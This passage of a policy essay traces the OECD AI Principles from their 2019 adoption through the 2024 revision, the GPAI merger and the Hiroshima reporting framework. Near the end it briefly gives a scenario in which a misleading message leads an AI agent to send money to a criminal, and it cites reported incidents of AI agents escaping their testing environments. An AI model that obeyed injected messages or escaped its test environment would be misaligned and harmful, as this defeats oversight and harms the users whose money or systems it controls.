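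Neither prohibition appears in the Recommendation. Secret profiling would conflict with its transparency principle in most cases, and a general citizen score would be difficult to reconcile with privacy and dignity, but a government could dispute both points by appealing to context. The obligations on fairness, accountability, safety and security all have counterparts in the Recommendation. Both texts also use the phrase "human determination". Borrowing is quite likely, since Rotenberg was in the group, though the right in the Universal Guidelines became an example of a safeguard in the Recommendation.

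### The case for broad wording

The best argument for the vague passages is that so many governments, especially the United States, accepted them. Newman pointed out that the Trump administration had said little about the ethics of AI until February 2019, and that countries were generally reluctant to make international agreements at the time. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February, two days after the experts finished in Dubai. In May his technology adviser Michael Kratsios went to Paris and called the adoption of the principles "a historic step".

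In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), Fiona Alexander, a senior official at the US Department of Commerce, presented the agreement as a way to foster innovation and trust while ensuring respect for democratic values. A government wary of regulation can share those aims with one planning new laws. A detailed right to explanation would have raised an old disagreement, with only five weeks to settle it, because the European Union already had a general data protection law with rules on automated decisions and the United States had no federal equivalent.

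This shows that broad wording was enough to win American support, but not that it was necessary. The governments might have accepted a narrow ban on secret profiling or a firmer duty to explain decisions, but there is no public record of anyone testing this in March.

### Adoption and later Adherents

The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, at its annual meeting of ministers. The OECD's statement from that meeting, *Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development* (2019), lists it alongside revised rules on capital movements and new guidelines against corruption in state-owned companies. All 36 member countries and six others signed up. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but according to the OECD, members that do not intend to implement a Recommendation usually abstain, so the members' unanimous support suggests that they intended to implement it.

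Malta and Ukraine joined within about a year and a half, and Egypt and Singapore by the end of 2023. That brought the total to 46 governments, according to the OECD's 2024 report to its Council, which the Austrian Federal Chancellery reproduces. They were the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Colombia and Costa Rica, which had signed in 2019 as non-members, were by then among the 38.

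The European Union moved to adhere in its own right in 2024. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a note of 23 April, reported that no member state had reservations and invited ministers to approve adherence in time for the OECD's meeting on 2 and 3 May. Approval depended on the OECD secretariat accepting a declaration by the European Commission. Based on the December 2023 total, the EU's adherence would bring the number of adherents to 47.

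### The G20 version

Japan, which had pressed for international AI principles since 2016, held the G20 presidency in 2019. It started preparing before the OECD text was official. On 10 May, Osamu Sudoh, one of Japan's two members in the expert group, moderated a G20 conference panel on human-centred AI that included Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD and a vice-president of Google.

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and agreed to "G20 AI Principles", which they attached to their statement. The leaders welcomed the same principles in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. Both groups called them non-binding and said that they came from the OECD Recommendation. The attachment reproduces the OECD's wording, but in it the G20 supports only the five values-based principles and takes note of the five recommendations to governments. Agreeing to the attachment did not make G20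 countries Adherents, so it did not commit them to the OECD's follow-up.

Six G20 countries had not signed the Recommendation in May: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China's agreement mattered most because the country had one of the world's two largest AI industries and had taken no part in the OECD negotiation. Russia had not signed, although it had sent two experts to the group. Once both had agreed, the principles were no longer a standard only among countries that already co-operated closely.

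China and Russia gave up little by agreeing, though. The text refers to human rights and democratic values, but their governments understand these terms very differently from most OECD members, and nobody could hold them to it. China probably would not have agreed to a ban on general government scoring of citizens, given its own plans for "social credit". On 17 June, between the two G20 meetings, a Chinese government committee also published eight principles of its own, including fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility.

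### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism published in 2019 came from people who raised an objection in order to answer it. Jay Modrall, a competition lawyer in Brussels, conceded in Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that texts of this kind are "for the most part general and in any case non-binding", which tempts companies to ignore them. He thought ignoring them would be a mistake because transparency, explainability and accountability are easy to turn into legislation, and political pressure to do so was growing. His reply is persuasive about the broad principles but less so about the details, because a legislator would still have to decide everything that "appropriate to the context" leaves open.

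Newman responded to the criticism that principles without enforcement would have little effect. She argued that if even a few of the most powerful OECD countries put them into national policy, those countries might have enough influence over multinational companies to set a worldwide standard. The OECD pointed to its privacy guidelines and its principles of corporate governance, which have been influential although they are not binding. These precedents show that non-binding texts can shape law, but the OECD chose its successes as examples. The Recommendation provides for practical guidance, monitoring by the digital committee and a report to the Council within five years, but it sets no penalty for governments that do nothing.

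The press commented on the limited membership. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted the absence of China and of several EU countries, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. Flood (2019), in *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards*, wrote more sharply that "China refuses to play". This was unfair, because China accepted the G20 version a month later. Newman replied that the Recommendation is open to countries outside the OECD, but only four more had joined by December 2023. The G20 therefore did more to widen support in one month than open membership did in over four years.

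## What the group left behind: the expert network, the Working Party and the revised principles (2020 to 2026)

The expert group finished its work in Dubai in February 2019, but the digital committee wanted similar advice on putting the Recommendation into practice. In July 2019 the committee agreed to create a successor, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), and it has renewed the network's mandate every year since. In 2022 it added a formal body of government officials, the Working Party on AI Governance, which now prepares changes to the Recommendation.

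### The expert network and the Working Party

ONE AI first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020. According to the OECD (2020), it had representatives from 30 countries, the European Commission, the four advisory committees and organisations such as UNESCO and the World Bank. Adam Murray of the US State Department chaired it. At least seven members of the 2018 group spoke at the meeting, including Marko Grobelnik, Jim Kurose, Marc Rotenberg and Jack Clark. By early 2024 the network had over 400 experts in six groups, which covered risk and accountability, AI incidents, computing and climate, AI futures, an index of national progress, and data and privacy.

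Under the OECD's terms of reference, governments and the advisory committees nominate experts, and each OECD country can nominate up to two members per group. A group's co-chairs decide whether to invite a nominee, and they and the secretariat can also invite experts who were not nominated. The secretariat chooses the co-chairs after consulting member countries. Terms last one year, and the co-chairs consider attendance when renewing them. Experts receive no pay, and most groups meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks.

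The groups can't make official decisions or issue guidance on the OECD's behalf. They aim for full consensus (nobody objects) but may settle for "rough consensus", which requires at least half the participants plus one. If a group reaches neither, the secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, as long as it describes the disagreement neutrally. Participants may not pass on what they hear or read, and public summaries leave out names unless the speakers agree. This makes it as hard for outsiders to find out who persuaded whom as it was with the 2018 group.

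The Working Party grew out of ONE AI's group on national AI policies, which the digital committee turned into an official body in early 2022. Governments nominate its members, mainly officials responsible for AI policy in OECD countries. The European Commission and the advisory committees also take part. The Working Party directs the committee's programme on AI, and the expert groups advise it.

| | 2018 expert group | ONE AI | Working Party |
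|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Informal | Informal | Official OECD body |
| Members | 55 people, about half of them officials | Over 400 experts in early 2024 | Mainly national officials |
| Task | Propose principles | Advise on AI policy and on implementing the principles | Direct the AI programme and support implementation |
| Role in the Recommendation's text | Wrote the first proposal | Can advise on changes | Prepares changes for the digital committee |

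Formally, ONE AI can't decide anything, and neither could AIGO. But AIGO had the advantage of writing first, and governments kept the basic structure of its text. When the OECD revised the Recommendation in 2024, the digital committee worked through the Working Party, so officials were in charge from the start. The experts still had some influence. When the OECD proposed that the accountability principle mention responsible business conduct, it referred to discussions in the network's group on risk and accountability.

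### The Observatory and its products

The OECD launched the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website, on the second day of ONE AI's first meeting. The site combines a database of national AI policies with data on subjects such as research, investment and jobs. At the launch, Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said officials wanted it because they need comparable material from other countries when they discuss a policy at home.

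Jessica Cussins Newman, who had defended the principles in 2019, hoped the Observatory would save officials time and also counter the pressure that competition between countries put on standards. In Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020), she warned that this competition could encourage some to "cut corners on issues like safety and accountability". She was predicting the Observatory's effect less than three months after its launch. By mid-2023 the site had more than 50,000 monthly users from 100 countries, which shows interest but not that any government chose a stricter policy because of it.

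The OECD has produced several tools and studies with the network's help or alongside its work:

- The 2022 framework for classifying AI systems helps officials judge risk in context, for example by separating a translation system from one that detects disease.
- The catalogue of tools and metrics lists methods for making AI trustworthy. It had over 700 entries in early 2024, of which 34 dealt specifically with generative AI.
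- The AI Incidents Monitor tracks reports of harm from AI. It started with international news coverage because organisations don't disclose many incidents, so it can miss harm that no journalist has noticed.
- The work on computing capacity includes a 2023 guide for governments planning national resources. Few Adherents had measured what they had and needed by 2024, though Canada and the United Kingdom had.
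- The AI Futures report considers the possible benefits and risks of more advanced AI. The expert group behind this work began in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.
- The 2024 public consultation on risk thresholds asked about setting levels of risk at which developers of advanced AI would have to take further precautions.

The classification framework has the clearest record of use outside the OECD. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on it for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

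### Evidence on implementation

In its five-year report to the Council, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024. The 46 Adherents and the European Union accounted for 850 of them. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one. In 2017, only a few countries had one.

The OECD also named governments that had used its work:

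- In the United States, NIST built its risk framework on the principles as well as on the classification framework.
- The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper set out principles for all sectors and left existing regulators to apply them.
- Israel's draft policy drew on the OECD AI Principles and also preferred regulation by sector.
- Korea put the principles into its national strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for trustworthy AI.

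These examples are better evidence of influence than the total number of initiatives, because they point to particular documents. But they still come from the OECD, which has an interest in showing that its standard matters. The OECD also describes the British case inconsistently. In different parts of the report, the British principles "reflect" the OECD's, are "based on" them, or belong to a white paper that "aligns directly" with them. Only "based on" means that the British government started from the OECD text. By 2023 many organisations had published principles on transparency, fairness and accountability, so a government could have arrived at a similar list without using the OECD's.

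The counts have a different weakness because governments report on themselves. National contact points supply the database's information twice a year, so a government with a diligent contact point may look more active than one without. The counts also treat small and large measures alike. The OECD's examples range from Korean textbooks on AI ethics to a Dutch rule requiring public authorities to assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. Some were only proposals, such as Canada's AI bill.

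The OECD concluded that the evidence "indicates progress" on each of the ten principles. Its strongest reservation was that governments needed to do more to monitor AI's effects on jobs and to implement rules for the workplace. The report does not define insufficient progress, so its verdict is of little help in identifying which principles governments have neglected.

The OECD supplemented the database with a questionnaire to Working Party delegates in December 2023. Seventeen respondents answered a question on the main opportunities of generative AI, and productivity ranked first. Only seven answered the equivalent question on risks, about 15 per cent of the number of Adherents. The OECD wrote that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, which may well be true, but seven replies are too few to establish it.

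The Adherents complained mainly that the principles are too general to turn easily into practical measures, although this broad wording had helped governments agree in 2019. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. They asked for detailed guidelines, training, technical standards and help with drafting policies.

The complaint is also relevant to measuring success. In February 2026 the OECD published a more systematic attempt at this, the OECD.AI Index. The index combines 28 indicators, based on data from the Observatory and new measures, to compare member countries (OECD, 2026). The OECD had to put indicators with different units on a common scale, fill gaps in the data and decide how much weight to give each indicator, so a country's position can depend partly on these choices.

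The index covers the OECD's five recommendations to governments but not its five values-based principles. A country could improve its score by training more AI specialists while its banks still gave rejected loan applicants no useful explanation. The index can show whether governments are building AI capacity, which is easier to measure than whether companies treat people fairly.

### The May 2024 revision

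The Council revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, six months after it had updated the definition of an AI system. The OECD considered the principles still suitable overall but wanted them to address generative AI and other developments since 2019. The main changes were these:

| Subject | 2019 text | May 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems | No principle on overriding or retiring them | Mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" |
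| Misuse | Systems should work properly under foreseeable misuse | Also asks for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse, and against uses outside the intended purpose |
| Information integrity | Nothing specific | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression |
| Risk management and traceability | Under robustness, security and safety | Under accountability, with a new reference to responsible business conduct |
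| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | Keeps this phrase and adds "environmental sustainability" |

The provision on harmful systems matters most for advanced AI. The OECD proposed it because of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a major topic at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Civil society groups had included a similar obligation on shutting systems down in their 2018 Universal Guidelines. The OECD version is softer, since it says mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate" and doesn't specify who must provide them or who decides that a system's behaviour has become unacceptable.

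Moving risk management to the accountability principle makes sense because, under the old arrangement, a reader could take it to be mainly about safety and security. A bank also needs to manage the risk that its credit-scoring system discriminates or reveals private information, even if the software works as its developers intended. The new text also covers risks to labour rights and intellectual property, and encourages AI actors to work with suppliers and users. Such cooperation would help a bank that buys a model from one company and data from another, because neither the bank nor its suppliers can see the whole system alone.

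The 2024 changes to the transparency principle, which the OECD described as a clarification, are mixed. The 2019 text called for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision only for people the decision harmed. The 2024 text extends this to everyone a system affects and adds the sources of the data, but AI actors need to provide the information only "where feasible and useful". Under a separate clause, they should still provide information that enables people to challenge a harmful output, but the clause does not specify what that information should contain. A woman whose bank refused her a loan might now learn where the data came from, but the bank could also justify telling her less on the grounds that more would not be feasible or useful.

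Another small edit changed the example of a safeguard from "capacity for human determination", a phrase the 2019 text shared with the Universal Guidelines, to "capacity for human agency and oversight". The new phrase makes monitoring explicit but is further from the idea that a person should make the final decision.

The OECD's own report went further on the environment than the revision did. In it, the OECD interpreted the first principle as supporting energy-efficient AI and discussed the water and electricity that computing consumes. The revision added only the two words on sustainability to that principle, although the recommendation on the digital ecosystem now also calls for that ecosystem to be "sustainable".

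The revision also set a slower timetable for review. The digital committee must report again within five years, by May 2029, and then at least every ten years. It may report sooner, which would be sensible given how much AI changed between 2019 and 2024.

### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), founded by Canada and France, began in June 2020 as an international initiative for research and pilot projects. The OECD hosted it, and so supported two overlapping networks of governments and experts for four years. At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, the two networks announced that they would combine under the GPAI name.

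The merged partnership started with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46, according to the OECD. There were also 46 Adherents in December 2023, but the lists differ. India, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Serbia are in the partnership but were not Adherents at that date, while Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine were Adherents but are not in the partnership.

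The merger therefore gave the OECD regular contact with important countries that had not accepted its Recommendation, especially India. China has not accepted the Recommendation and is not a member of the merged partnership.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 gave the OECD a more direct link to AI companies. During its G7 presidency in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of discussions on generative AI. That December, G7 leaders endorsed a policy framework that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code builds on the OECD AI Principles, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. At the G7's request, the OECD then designed a way for organisations to report publicly on how they follow the code.

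*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* records that twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the reporting framework between July and September 2024. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and published 25 reports that year. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its analysis of the first cycle, covers 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD (2025) found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

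Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, also reviewed the first cycle. They found that the flexible format attracted different kinds of organisations and that preparing a report had internal benefits. They also found that the reports were hard to compare and that the framework's purpose and intended readers were unclear. They recommended stronger verification.

Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in late May 2026, deals with some of these problems. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations claim to follow a practice and then see what they mean by it. It is also simpler for small companies and covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. By the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to IT-Online.

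According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026), 31 reports had arrived by September. The deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next full analysis is 15 January 2027, so some of the companies that pledged may still submit reports.

The most useful early findings concern AI agents. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi reported that 26 of the 31 organisations built or used agents:

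- 20 of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 explained how they handled agents in risk management across the lifecycle.
- 8 assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent could reach.

The last figure is low for something so important. A company might test a language model and find that it answers questions safely. If the company then connects the model to its email and payment systems, a misleading message could cause the model to send money to a criminal. A test of the model alone would not reveal this. However, the figures cover only what organisations chose to report, so the other 18 may also make such assessments.

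Participation is voluntary, and the OECD makes the organisations solely responsible for the accuracy of their reports. It recognises participants without endorsing their practices or certifying that they follow the code. Version 2.0 therefore helps readers compare reports much more than it helps them verify what the reports say. A regulator could use the reports to decide what to ask a company, but would need other evidence to check the answers.

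Political support also looks uncertain. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), including the former OECD director Andrew Wyckoff, noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts from their June 2026 summit, weeks after the launch of version 2.0. Meanwhile, other forums were growing. All 193 UN member states could attend a new dialogue on AI governance in July, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

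### How far this work covers advanced AI

The OECD's work now covers advanced AI much more directly than it did in 2019. The principles deal with misuse and loss of control, and the Hiroshima reports contain information from several leading developers. But the OECD has not set a level of capability or risk at which a company must stop training a model or withhold it from the public. The Recommendation also does not require independent testing before release.

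Even before the 2024 revision, several Adherents told the OECD that the principles might not be enough to control the risks of AI without measures such as regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems, and called for further standards and methods of checking them. The revision did not fully meet that request, because it changed the content of the principles without adding a way to test whether they work.

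Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé began their OECD guest article of 4 December 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, with recent incidents in which AI agents from major developers had escaped their testing environments. Ordinary risk assessment combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but they argued that for many risks of advanced AI nobody can estimate either with confidence. There is little historical evidence, the systems change quickly, and tests do not always predict how a system will behave in use.

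This is a problem for the accountability principle, which calls for systematic risk management but doesn't cover what to do when the risks are unknown. It also makes risk thresholds harder to apply, since a company can't easily tell whether it has crossed a line it can't measure. Régis and her co-authors suggested that governments put more effort into limiting the damage when something goes wrong, by reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to change course. For a bank that relies on AI agents, this could mean limiting how much money an agent can move and keeping staff who can take over its work.
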